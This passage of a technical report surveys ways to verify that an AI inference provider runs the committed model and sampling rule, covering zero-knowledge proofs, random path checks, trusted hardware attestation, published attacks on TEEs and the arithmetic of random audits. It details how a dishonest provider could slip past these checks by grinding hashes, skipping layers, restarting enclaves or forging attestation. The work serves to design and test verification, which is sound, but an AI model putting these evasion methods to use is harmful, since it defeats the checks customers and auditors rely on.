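The attack saves the most money when the provider has to prove only the few responses that an auditor selects, because each proof still has to cover the large model's equations. If the provider had to prove every response, at about 50 times the cost of running the model, even generating the answers for free would cut its total bill by only about 2%. The provider could still gain by charging a large model's price for a model that was cheap to train.

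A public reference for the weights prevents this, and Gong and colleagues exclude such cases from their attack. With Sable, anyone can download the open model, run the published conversion program and compare the resulting commitment with the provider's. Weights that the provider had chosen in secret would give a different commitment. The commitments can also differ even if the provider is honest, because the conversion uses floating-point arithmetic and can round a few values differently on other hardware. It is therefore safer if the model's developer publishes the integer weights as well.

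For a closed model, an auditor with access to the weights could inspect them, recompute the commitment and publish it. The provider could also run a benchmark and prove its answers under the same commitment it uses for customers. This would tie the benchmark score to the weights in service, and customers care more about something like that score than about the number of weights. Without either check, the commitment only prevents the provider from changing models later. A provider could commit to the coarse copy from the restaurant example on the first day, and its proofs would still be valid for every answer.

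## Can proofs cover a closed model served in ordinary arithmetic?

Most commercial services run their models in floating-point arithmetic and keep the weights and hidden prompt secret. Proofs like Solberg's would require such a service to switch to an integer version of its model, and the two versions can differ often. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a system that proves randomly chosen parts of an integer version. That version's top token matched the original model's at only about 85% of 334,705 positions.

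This mismatch can also leak the provider's secrets. If the provider serves one version and tries to prove the other, the proof fails whenever the two pick different tokens, and those failures depend on values the provider wants to hide. Song calculates that even if only one honest response in a million lacks a proof, someone who sends about a million requests has a real chance of learning something about the hidden computation.

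Song's FlashProve-Next, published in November 2026, keeps the floating-point model and proves a weaker statement. The provider shows that it holds a record of a computation that used the committed weights, prompt and sampling rule and produced the visible response. It also shows that less than a set share of the computation falls outside the rounding error expected from an honest run, and less than a set share of the tokens break the sampling rule. Both limits are one half by default.

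### Committing first, choosing the checks later

The protocol has five steps:

1. Before serving anyone, the provider publishes a commitment to its deployed weights, number formats, hidden prompts, sampling rule and secret sampling key. A one-time proof shows that the commitment is well formed.
2. While the model answers a request, the serving software records the inputs and outputs of its main operations.
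3. After the response ends, the provider hashes these records into one short value, which fixes them.
4. A hash of that value, the request and the response selects random parts of the computation and random tokens.
5. The provider produces a zero-knowledge proof that the selected parts are correct. The proof also hides which parts they were.

*Seal, Then Sample* also fixes the records before selecting what to prove. Song reports that proving 5 of the 163 blocks of Llama 2 70B took 1,259 seconds. The paper does not claim that its proofs are zero-knowledge, so they do not suit a provider with secret weights.

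FlashProve-Next uses the committed weights only inside zero-knowledge proofs, so one commitment can support any number of proofs. A provider that edits its hidden prompt has to publish a new commitment, so customers can see that something has changed, but not what.

The software selects pieces of work in proportion to the compute they take, and draws separately from the work on the prompt and on the answer. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the answer accounts for about 5% of the compute. If both were in one pool, a provider could generate the whole answer with a model that uses less compute and stay far below the threshold of one half.

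### How much rounding error is honest?

Each check covers a small piece of the computation, such as one matrix multiplication. The proof recalculates that piece's output from the inputs the provider recorded, and accepts the recorded output if it lies within a certified radius. This radius is the largest error that honest hardware and software could make on those inputs.

The radius has to depend on the inputs. Suppose an operation adds 100 and −99, and each number may be off by up to one part in 256, the largest rounding error of bf16, a common 16-bit format. The result is 1, but the rounding error could be as large as 199/256, or about 0.78. If the operation adds 0.5 and 0.5, the result is again 1, but the error is at most about 0.004. A tolerance set as a fixed percentage of the result would either reject honest work in the first case or accept large errors in the second.

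*TAO* (2025) had already calculated error limits for separate operations, because carrying them through a whole deep model is impractical. Song measured how quickly such limits grow in Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights. With one check per layer, a rigorous limit would typically be 7 × 10⁸⁷ times as large as the change the layer makes, so any output would pass.

In Song's tests, none of the 392,928 pieces checked from honest runs of two small models fell outside the narrower limits, although the closest reached 99.4% of its limit. A later test of five models, the largest with 30 billion weights, found no false rejections among about 1.85 million pieces. These results depend on the provider's settings. By default, the machine-learning library PyTorch allows some partial sums to be stored in 16 bits. With that setting, three quarters of the tested prompt-processing results for two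 operations in Qwen3-0.6B exceeded their limits, by a factor of up to 31. A provider that left the default on could not prove honest work. Turning it off and computing logits in 32 bits reduced throughput by 1.2% to 2.7%.

Quantization is clearly detectable. When Song simulated 8-bit weights, every matrix multiplication that used them exceeded its limit, and these multiplications made up 68% of the computation.

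Skipping layers was harder to catch because any weights multiplied by zero give zero. A provider that skipped half the layers and recorded zeros as their inputs saved 38% of the computation, yet pieces making up only 0.01% of the computation failed the checks. Song addresses this by counting a piece as bad if anything that feeds into it, up to three stages back, is bad, which raised the share to 98.7%.

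### A sampling rule designed to be proved

Gumbel-max would need one keyed random number for each of the 151,936 tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary, at every position the proof checks. Inverse-CDF sampling needs only one, but a small error in any token's weight moves the boundaries of all the tokens after it. Song combines the two:

1. The software uses a table of exponentials to turn each logit into a whole-number weight, and then applies top-p.
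2. It divides the vocabulary into buckets of 32 neighbouring tokens and adds up the weights in each.
3. It adds keyed Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each bucket's total and picks the bucket with the highest result.
4. It picks a token within that bucket by inverse-CDF sampling, using one more keyed number.

Qwen3's vocabulary fills 4,748 buckets, so the rule needs 4,749 random numbers per token instead of 151,936.

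Suppose restaurants A and B share a bucket and C has its own. At temperature 1, their weights are proportional to 7.389, 2.718 and 1. The bucket totals are therefore 10.107 and 1, with logarithms 2.313 and 0. If u is 0.30 for the first bucket and 0.80 for the second, the noise values are −0.186 and 1.500. Adding these to the logarithms gives 2.128 and 1.500, so the first bucket is chosen. Within that bucket, A covers the first 73.1% of the interval from 0 to 1 and B covers the rest, so a third random number of 0.80 selects B. The probability of B is the bucket's probability, 0.910, times B's share of the bucket, 0.269. This is 0.245, the same as in ordinary sampling.

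The logits come from the provider's usual floating-point model, but the provider has to replace its sampler. On Qwen3-0.6B, the new sampler reduced vLLM's generation throughput by 3.8% to 7.2%. It has no top-k setting yet, so a service that advertises a top-k of 20, Qwen3's default, would have to change its specification. The provider also can't use the usual form of speculative decoding, which accepts drafted tokens at random. Instead, the large model's logits and the keyed noise determine one token at each position, and the software keeps drafted tokens only until one differs from the token determined for its position.

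### Which tokens the check accepts

To check a token, the proof recalculates the logits from the model's last recorded internal values and the committed output weights. It also calculates R, the most that any of an honest provider's logits could differ from the recalculated ones. The top token's logit may be too high by R while another token's is too low by R, so the gap between them may be off by 2R. At temperature T, this changes a token's weight relative to the top token's by a factor of up to about *e*^δ, where δ is roughly 2R/T.

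The proof therefore gives each token a lowest and a highest possible weight. It accepts the returned token if all of the following hold:

- Top-p could have kept the token.
- The token's bucket, at its highest possible total, scores at least as high as every other bucket at its lowest.
- The last random number could have fallen within the token's part of the line.

Song proved in Lean that every token an honest provider could have drawn passes, as long as the provider's software stays within the rounding limits. An honest provider's rounding then never causes a refusal, which avoids the leak that an integer version would create.

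The check can also accept tokens that the provider did not draw. In the restaurant example, let δ be 0.1, a plausible value for 16-bit logits. The bucket with A and B still wins, by at least 2.028 to 1.600, so the proof would reject C. B passes, as it should. But A passes too, because the lowest weights of A and B add up to 9.145, and 80% of that is 7.316, which is below A's highest weight of 7.389. The provider can therefore return either A or B. With 32-bit logits, δ is about 0.0025, the same calculation gives 8.065 instead of 7.316, and only B passes.

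In general, a provider that knows the key can return a given token with probability at most about (1 + 2δ)π + δβ, where π is the token's probability and β is the probability of its bucket.

| Logits | δ at temperature 1 | Limit for C, honest share 0.090 | Limit for B, honest share 0.245 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.0025 | 0.091 | 0.248 |
| 16-bit, low estimate | 0.08 | 0.112 | 0.357 |
| 16-bit, high estimate | 0.24 | 0.155 | 0.581 |

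B's frequency can differ more from its true probability than C's can, because B shares a bucket with A. With 32-bit logits, even a token with a true probability near zero could appear in about 0.2% of draws if its bucket contains a very likely token. Song requires 32-bit logits for this reason, and also requires the provider to publish δ with its commitment. The band widens as the temperature falls, to about 0.01 at a temperature of 0.2, and nobody has measured it for models with around 70 billion weights.

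### Why 105 draws?

If half the tokens in a response break the sampling rule, one random draw misses them with probability 1/2, and 105 independent draws all miss them with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵.

A provider that dislikes the selection can grind, changing a random value in its records until the hash gives a better one. The chance that any attempt succeeds is at most the number of attempts times the chance for each. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service, which would take more than 500 years at a billion per second. The chance of a false acceptance is then at most

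2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹.

The target for all errors together is 2⁻⁴⁰, so this leaves half for failures elsewhere in the proof. With 104 draws, the sampling error alone would use all of it.

For a threshold s, the number of draws k must satisfy 2⁶⁴ × (1 − s)ᵏ ≤ 2⁻⁴¹. The system needs k draws from each of three pools: work on the prompt, work on the answer, and generated tokens.

| Threshold | Draws per pool | Total draws | Relative proving cost |
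|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

When an auditor supplies the seed, the provider can no longer retry in private. For this mode, Song allows 2³⁰ attempts and a total error of 2⁻²⁰, which requires 51 draws per pool, or 153 in total.

### What can pass below the threshold

At the default threshold, the proved statement remains true even when just under half the tokens break the sampling rule. Song acknowledges that the guarantee permits this in every response. Getting such a response accepted is harder than the threshold implies, because every token that the software draws has to pass. The chance of acceptance depends on how many tokens the provider changes and how often it retries.

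| Tokens that break the rule | Chance that 105 draws miss them | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 35% | 3 |
| 10% | 0.0016% | 64,000 |
| 25% | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10¹³ |
| 49% | 2 × 10⁻³¹ | 5 × 10³⁰ |

A provider therefore can't feasibly change half the tokens without detection, but it could change a tenth, since 64,000 rounds of hashing take little time. If an auditor supplies the seed, the provider gets only one attempt, and with 51 draws it would escape detection only about 0.5% of the time after changing a tenth of the tokens.

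Neither mode protects a customer against the provider that takes a commission from restaurant C. Suppose the provider replaces A with C at one position in a 500-token answer and samples the rest correctly, so that only one token breaks the rule. The 105 public draws miss that token 81% of the time, and if they catch it, the provider can retry. The auditor's 51 draws miss it 90% of the time. The provider could also grind its nonce, which breaks no rule.

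Checking all 500 tokens would expose the replacement with fewer checks than the 691 draws needed for a threshold of 0.1. Song's system always makes the same number of draws, even for short answers, so that no one can learn anything about the response from the number.

Version 1 also excludes requests in which the customer sets the temperature or top-p, or asks for log-probabilities. The provider commits to its own sampling settings and can still answer excluded requests, but without a proof.

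A provider can skip some of the computation on long prompts because attention gives most of the earlier tokens very little weight, and skipping those with the least weight changes the result by less than the rounding limit. In an experiment that assumed perfect knowledge of the weights, Song found that a provider could skip 12% to 15% of the computation at 4,096 tokens and 52% to 55% at 32,768. Recording one extra number for each attention calculation reduced the savings at 32,768 tokens to 33% to 37%. A real provider would have to guess which tokens to skip, so it would probably save less.

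### Measured costs and partial results

Song has proved complete responses only from small models:

| Model | Draws | Proving time | Total time | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, public selection | 315 | 3,752 s | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12.0 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B, auditor's seed | 153 | 450 s | 570 s | 8 MiB | 10.8 s |
| Qwen3-4B, development test | 6 | 160 s | 273 s | 8 MiB | 7.2 s |

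Better software explains only part of the drop from 3,752 to 450 seconds, because the second test also made fewer than half as many draws and ran on a different GPU, with 84 gigabytes of memory instead of 16. In the first test, the total time was about 1,000 times as long as the model took to generate the response, which had 116 hidden reasoning tokens and 10 visible ones. In the second, it was about 103 times as long. The one-time proof for the commitment took another hour.

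The results for larger models are partial. The Qwen3-4B test drew only two tokens to check, so if half the tokens in a response were false, it would miss them all one time in four. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a proof took 1.5 seconds, but it covered only 64 blocks of weights, revealed those weights and did not link the calculation to the text the customer received. Song has also not finished the argument that the faster proof method is zero-knowledge.

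Recording slows generation. The first version of the recorder cut Qwen3-0.6B's throughput by 53% to 85%, because the software stopped at every step to copy data off the GPU. A later version copied the data in the background and cut Qwen3-4B's throughput by 1% to 13%, depending on the number and length of requests.

At these prices, Song expects a provider to prove no more than 1% of its responses. *IMMACULATE* (2026) also relies on occasional proofs. An auditor sends ordinary-looking queries, waits for the responses, then reveals itself and asks for a proof. To commit to the logits as it answers, the provider stores about one kilobyte per token even for the largest open models, whereas Song's recorder captures about 820 kilobytes per token for Qwen3-0.6B.

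### Opening random paths through the model

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the customer checks a random path through the model's computation instead of receiving a proof of the computation. The server commits to the model's activations, and the customer replies with a random challenge. The challenge selects a path from one number in the output back to the input, moving at each stage to one of the numbers that fed into the current one. For each number on the path, the server reveals all the inputs and weights used to calculate it, and the customer recalculates the number from them.

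On an RTX 3090 GPU, committing to the activations of Llama 2 7B took 5.8 milliseconds and checking one path took 12.4 milliseconds. On the same machine, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the computation and 2.4 seconds to verify it. The path check has a larger proof, at 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

To get this speed, the customer has to accept an assumption called trace separation, which holds that two models with clearly different outputs also have clearly different activations, in so many places that a random path will include some of them. The evidence is experimental. Anchuri and colleagues found measurable differences in every layer between Llama 2 7B and its chat version. They also tried to forge the chat version's activations, and the forgeries never came close to the true values on about 3.5 million paths. But this test measures how far forgeries are from the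 honest activations, and a forger only needs numbers that are consistent with one another along most paths. Anchuri and colleagues also left quantized models, the most likely cheap substitute, for future work.

The method does not yet suit closed models, because every proof reveals weights and activations. Anchuri and colleagues suggest using a zero-knowledge proof for each path, which should still take much less computation than proving the whole model, but they have not built this.

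The check also doesn't cover the draw, but it outputs the full list of token probabilities, so a customer with an agreed seed could make the draw from that list. However, a random path is unlikely to catch a change to a single probability. Llama 2 has 32,000 possible tokens, and each path starts from one of them. If the server raises only the logit for restaurant C, one path has a 1 in 32,000 chance of finding the change. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose opening more paths. A 90% chance of catching the server would take about 74,000 paths, or about 250 gigabytes of proof for one token if each path added 3.4 megabytes.

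## What does trusted hardware guarantee about sampling?

With trusted hardware, the provider runs the model once, in its usual arithmetic, and the processor signs a statement identifying the program it started. This slows the service only slightly, but the customer has to trust the processor's manufacturer. No proof system that hides the weights is yet practical for proving every answer of a large commercial model.

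A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that the host should not be able to read or change. The host is the server's own software, including the hypervisor that runs its virtual machines, and whoever controls that software. In data centres, a TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine, which holds a complete operating system and its programs. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA extended the protection to GPUs with the H100.

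### How a customer checks the program

Attestation is the process by which the hardware tells a customer what is running in the TEE. For a language model on a GPU, it can work like this:

1. The processor starts the virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the host never receives. It also hashes the initial software and settings. The result is the measurement.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode and encrypts its links to the processor and to other GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain that it releases the keys for these links only after the attestation checks succeed.
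3. The program loads the weights and hashes them. In the protocol of *Attestable Audits* (2025), it compares the hash with a published value and stops if they differ.
4. The program creates a key pair for encrypted connections. The customer sends a nonce, and the processor signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and the public key. The GPU signs a report of its own.
5. The customer checks both reports and sends the prompt over a connection that uses the reported key.

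The customer, or software acting for them, must check that the signatures lead back to the chip makers' certificates and that the nonce is the one the customer sent. The firmware must be current, and debugging must be off because it lets the host look inside the protected environment. The measurement and the hash of the weights must match the expected values.

Those expected values are of little use unless someone has examined the code they represent. If the sampling code contains a line that slightly raises restaurant C's logit, the processor still measures the code, and every report is valid. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) relies on users to review the code themselves or trust an auditor who has. If the source code is public, anyone can compile it and compare the measurements, as long as compiling it twice gives identical files. If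 it is secret, an auditor has to do this and publish the result.

The provider could also change the expected values later. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a signed public list of approved hashes for the model, prompt template and software. The list is entered in a tamper-evident log before the system is used, so the operator cannot later change the approved configuration without detection.

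A measurement taken at startup also misses anything the program reads later. If the program reads the sampling temperature from a file on the host's disk, the provider can edit the file without changing the measurement. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) therefore proposes that the attestation report cover the weights, the code, the sampler's settings and any rules that alter the logits, and that the service sign and log every later change.

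### The model and the sampling rule

If the report covers all of this, it supports the claims about both the model and the sampling rule. This approach works for closed models, because the customer sees only hashes of the weights. It also works for any sampling rule, including top-k and speculative decoding, which Song's proof system does not yet support in their usual form. Benign numerical noise is not a problem, because nobody has to repeat the calculation and compare the results.

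The startup report doesn't cover any particular answer. A customer who receives an answer over the encrypted connection knows where it came from but can't prove it to anyone else. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) adds a signed statement for each answer, linking it to the hash of the weights, the hidden prompt and the input.

Attestation shows which code ran, but the code can still be wrong. In August 2025, Anthropic's top-k routine had a bug that dropped the most likely token. The routine would have passed attestation unless a reviewer had found the bug first, and reading the source code might not have revealed it because the bug came partly from the compiler.

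For a closed model, the hash of the weights, like a cryptographic commitment, shows only that the model has not changed. *Attestable Audits* addresses this weakness by running a benchmark inside a TEE, which signs the score together with the hash of the model. A second TEE later serves customers and loads only that model.

### Where the random numbers come from

Programs usually get their random numbers from the operating system, which collects unpredictable values from processor instructions and devices. In a virtual machine, the host supplies many of these devices. Even a genuine program that relied on one of them could draw its tokens using numbers the provider chose.

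Processor instructions that generate random values can also fail. AMD's *RDSEED Failure on AMD “Zen 5” Processors* (2025) disclosed that one such instruction could return 0 far too often while reporting success. The fault affected the 16-bit and 32-bit forms but not the 64-bit form. The affected chips included the EPYC 9005 server processors, which support SEV-SNP. AMD rated the fault's severity 7.2 out of 10 and warned that a local attacker could influence the values. It dated its first server fix 28 October 2025 and continued to issue fixes for other chips until late December.

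Suppose a sampler takes a 32-bit seed directly from this instruction. Whenever the instruction fails, the seed is 0. If seed 0 gives u = 0.95, the model tells every affected customer who asks the restaurant question to visit C, and the attestation report is valid each time. Careful software combines several sources of randomness, so one bad value does little harm.

One of AMD's temporary workarounds lets whoever starts a virtual machine hide the instruction from it with a single option. Software that then falls back on a device supplied by the host is worse off than before, so a program that needs trustworthy random numbers should not start without a source inside the processor.

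### Restarting until the answer suits

A provider can also choose among results without changing the random numbers. Shiina and colleagues note that TEEs do not guarantee availability, which means the host can stop a program at any time. If answers pass through the provider's own servers before reaching the customer, the provider can read each one, restart the program to get another, and forward the one it prefers. This has the same effect as trying several seeds. The provider could also avoid restarts by sending the same prompt to ten identical TEEs, all with valid reports.

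Encrypting answers all the way to the customer makes it harder for the host to filter them, because the host can no longer read them. But the host can still estimate an answer's length from the amount of encrypted data leaving the TEE. Suppose half of all answers to a question run past 400 tokens, and a provider that charges a flat monthly fee cuts the connection when an answer passes that length. If the customer's software automatically reconnects and requests a new answer, and the provider cuts the connection at most twice per question, only one in eight final answers will run past 400 tokens.

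Someone who can pick among random draws can use them to smuggle out data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) therefore assumes that a trusted generator ties the random numbers to the request, and that the number of retries is limited and can be audited.

A program in a TEE can meet the first condition by computing the seed from the prompt, the settings and a nonce that the customer sends. The same request then gives the same seed after a restart, so the provider gains nothing by trying again, although it can still withhold the answer. The sampler also needs no random input from the host. The nonce used for attestation only shows that the report is new, so the reviewed code must also pass a nonce to the sampler.

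Two details decide whether this works:

- **The secret key:** The provider of a closed model may want to mix a secret key into the seed, to stop customers from working out the logits. If the program makes a new key each time it starts, every restart gives a new draw. The key therefore has to survive restarts. Shiina and colleagues' system solves a similar problem for the keys that encrypt conversations: a second TEE stores them and releases them only to a program with the expected measurement.
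- **Numerical noise:** The host can influence which requests the program processes together, and a different batch can tip a near tie. If two runs agree on 99.9% of tokens, a 500-token answer has about a 39% chance of containing at least one difference . Batch-invariant kernels would close this gap.

### How much speed confidential mode costs

The throughput lost in confidential mode depends more on the software and the workload than on the GPU. The table compares tokens per second with confidential mode off and on.

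| Model and hardware | Load | Off | On | Loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, one H100 | 1 request at a time | 117 | 99 | 15.4% | Cai and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B, one H100 | 64 at a time | 971 | 943 | 2.9% | Cai and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, one B200, standard SGLang | 64 at a time | 11,137 | 6,805 | 38.9% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Nemotron-3-Super 120B, one B200 | 64 at a time | 2,637 | 2,592 | 1.7% | Asad and Grunseid |
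| MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | 32 at a time | 2,586 | 2,493 | 3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7, four B200s | 32 at a time | 2,458 | 2,420 | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |

The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation after the H100's. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, found that confidential mode barely affects the GPU's arithmetic. The slowdown comes from encrypting data sent between the processor and the GPUs. The 38.9% loss arose at the sampling step because the GPU sat idle after each token while the processor read back the result. A patched version of SGLang reads the result in the background, and with it a 72-billion-weight Qwen model showed no measurable loss at up to 32 simultaneous requests with 256-token answers.

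When several GPUs share a model, encrypting the traffic between them reduces performance by a larger percentage for short answers, because most of that traffic occurs while the GPUs process the prompt. With eight B200s and 1,024-token prompts, the loss was 14.4% for 256-token answers and about 1% to 4% for 2,048-token answers.

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) measured how much confidential computing slowed a rented cloud server with one H100. Mistral 7B fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second at 10 requests per second, a loss of 15.0%. Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 994 to 820 at 5 requests per second, a loss of 17.5%. The paper gives these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the lower figure. The first token also took 22% to 28% longer to arrive. Wang and colleagues suggest planning for 15% to 25% more capacity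 on similar servers.

Small workloads also lose the most performance on the H200. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the penalty for Llama 3.1 8B shrank as batches and prompts grew. A busy provider with up-to-date software can therefore expect to lose a few percent on long answers, while one with an unpatched serving engine could lose more than a third. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long it takes to start the virtual machine or produce the reports.

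### Which services offer it

The largest services have been slow to offer attestation to their customers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September survey of ways to govern running AI systems, reports that Google and Amazon both sell the underlying technology, but neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offered model responses from a TEE through its API. The survey found no documentation of confidential inference from Anthropic or OpenAI. It estimates that companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator required it. In November, Shiina and colleagues listed Microsoft's Azure AI Confidential Inferencing as an existing service and said similar efforts were under way at OpenAI and Anthropic.

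These projects aim mainly to keep prompts private. For that purpose, customers need to know that the code does not leak their data, but they don't need a hash of the weights or the sampling settings. A service can have sound attestation for privacy and still leave customers unable to check which model answers them. Anyone using attestation to check sampling has to look at what the measurement covers.

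Song points out that this kind of attestation depends on particular GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic has served Claude on TPUs, so a service could attest all its NVIDIA servers and still leave some customers without a report.

### Attacks on the hardware

Since autumn 2025, researchers have repeatedly shown that someone with access to a server can defeat these protections. Several of the attacks require a small device inside the machine.

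| Attack | Access needed | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Brief physical access to a server with older DDR4 memory | Can compromise attestation and alter protected programs |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access to a DDR4 server with a 3rd-generation Intel Xeon | Can read data protected by SGX, an older Intel TEE |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access to a server with current DDR5 memory, and control of its operating system | Can sign false attestation reports with an extracted Intel key |
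| DDRop (2026) | Brief physical access to a DDR5 server, and control of its software | Can give its own program a false measurement on Intel TDX |
| Mior (2026) | Control of an AMD server's hypervisor and BIOS, and an attached device such as a graphics card | Can read and change protected memory and give its own program a false measurement |

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe equipment that costs under $1,000 and could be assembled by a hobbyist from second-hand parts. They extracted an Intel Provisioning Certification Key, which vouches for the keys that sign attestation reports, from a machine that Intel's system rated fully up to date. With that key they could sign any report. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU programs without a TEE, by presenting a report from a different computer. On AMD's newest server chips, they recovered signing keys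 from a program inside a confidential virtual machine.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a device built from $159 of parts. The attacker needs brief physical access once, to install the device, and can do the rest through software. The researchers gave an altered virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one, and Intel's software then signed the false report. A provider could use this attack to run a sampler that favours restaurant C while every customer sees the hash of the honest program.

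Mior is an attack that needs no device attached to the memory, and XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own page, calls it software-only. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers demonstrated it on one current EPYC processor and consider two earlier generations potentially affected. Skyfall, announced the same week, lets a malicious host read secrets such as a disk-encryption key from an AMD confidential virtual machine.

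### How the chip makers replied

Intel and AMD treat software attacks differently from attacks that require physical access to the machine. AMD lists security firmware for Mior dated 12 August 2026 and planned to send server makers a further update in December. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix for TEE.fail, because AMD does not claim that SEV-SNP resists physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also calls such attacks out of scope. SecurityWeek reported that both companies had given the same answer to Battering RAM.

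Existing chips may not be fixable anyway. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it cannot change the memory encryption with an update, so they expect this kind of attack to remain practical for the foreseeable future. AMD has made at least one exception, for a different attack that requires physical access. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers updates, the first dated December 2025, and describes them as extra protection beyond what AMD promises.

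### When the suspect owns the machine

The attacks that Intel and AMD exclude are reasonable exclusions for ordinary cloud use. A company that rents a server mostly fears hackers, other tenants and the occasional dishonest employee, and it relies on the cloud operator for physical security. A customer checking a model provider's sampling must consider that the provider itself may be dishonest. A provider with its own data centre can open any server, install any BIOS and take as long as it likes, so the excluded attacks are the ones that matter most in this case.

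A provider may need to compromise only one processor rather than every server in its fleet, because it can use a key like the one extracted in TEE.fail to sign reports for programs on any computer.

Attestation still makes it harder for a provider to pass off dishonesty as an accident. A misrouted request, an undisclosed 4-bit copy or a wrong temperature would change a report that covered the weights and settings. A software fault can't produce a valid signature on a false measurement, so to hide such a change, a provider would have to deliberately attack its own hardware, and the employees who helped could reveal it. Many documented departures from stated distributions look like mistakes or ways to save money, and attestation would expose the ones that change what it measures.

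A provider can offer stronger evidence by renting servers from a separate cloud company that controls the building, the hypervisor and the BIOS, because the provider would then need that company's help to tamper with the hardware. This reassures customers only if the attestation report shows where the server is, since a report signed with a stolen key could come from anywhere. Chuang and colleagues say that some operators have begun to verify locations, and that a stricter system would accept only listed processors known to be in secure buildings.

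The customer also has to be sure that their connection reaches the server they verified. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could let a customer verify a genuine TEE and then divert the encrypted connection to another machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

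## How much checking is enough, and what does it cost?

Attestation can cover every response. Cryptographic proofs take so much computation that a provider can produce them for only a small share of its responses, and an auditor who replays responses also has to pick a sample. The chance of detecting cheating from such a sample depends mostly on how often the provider cheats.

### The arithmetic of random audits

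Suppose a provider cheats on a fraction f of its responses, and a verifier checks n responses at random with a method that always detects cheating. Each check has probability 1 − f of landing on an honest response, so the verifier finds no cheating with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. If the provider cheats on 1% of responses, a verifier who checks 300 will miss it with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049.

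The size of the service hardly matters. The same 300 audits are enough for a million responses a day or a billion. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one bad response, the verifier needs about 3/f audits:

| Share of bad responses | Audits needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |

If the method recognises only one bad response in ten, the verifier needs about ten times as many audits.

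Random audits therefore work badly against rare or targeted cheating. Suppose the provider redraws once whenever the first answer isn't restaurant C, but only for one town, which makes up 1 in 10,000 restaurant questions. It redraws 91% of that town's answers, so the verifier needs about 33,000 audits of restaurant questions. If restaurant questions are 1 in 1,000 of all requests, the verifier needs about 33 million audits drawn from all requests. Random audits help even less when a customer worries about one particular answer, because auditing 1 response in 1,000 leaves that answer unchecked 99.9% of the time.

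*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a paper on auditing the training and use of closed models, suggests aiming checks at the most likely targets. The difficulty is knowing where to look, but an auditor who suspects the right town needs only two audits of questions about it for a 99% chance of catching a redraw.

### What occasional proofs cost

Solberg's system takes 45 times as long to prove four 4,096-token texts together as to serve them. A provider that proves one response in 100 at that price adds 45% to its computing costs, and one that proves one in 1,000 adds 4.5%. Since the number of audits can stay fixed as traffic grows, large services pay much less per response. For 300 proofs a day:

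| Responses per day | Share proved | Added computing |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3% | 135% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 13.5% |
| 1 million | 0.03% | 1.35% |
| 100 million | 0.0003% | 0.0135% |

At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per 4,096-token proof, the 300 proofs cost about $19.

A provider can also save money by proving only part of each response, but this is a poor way to find small faults. In a test of *Seal, Then Sample* on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, proving 7 of the 47 blocks took 22% as long as proving all of them. The system always proves the first and last blocks, so it chose five at random from the other 45. If one of those 45 is false, the five choices include it 11% of the time. Fully proving 22% of the responses would take the same computing time and find the fault 22% of the time. But if 22 of the 45 blocks are false, as they might be if the whole model were replaced,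 the five choices include at least one false block 97% of the time, so partial proofs work much better than full proofs of 22% of the responses.

### When an audit counts

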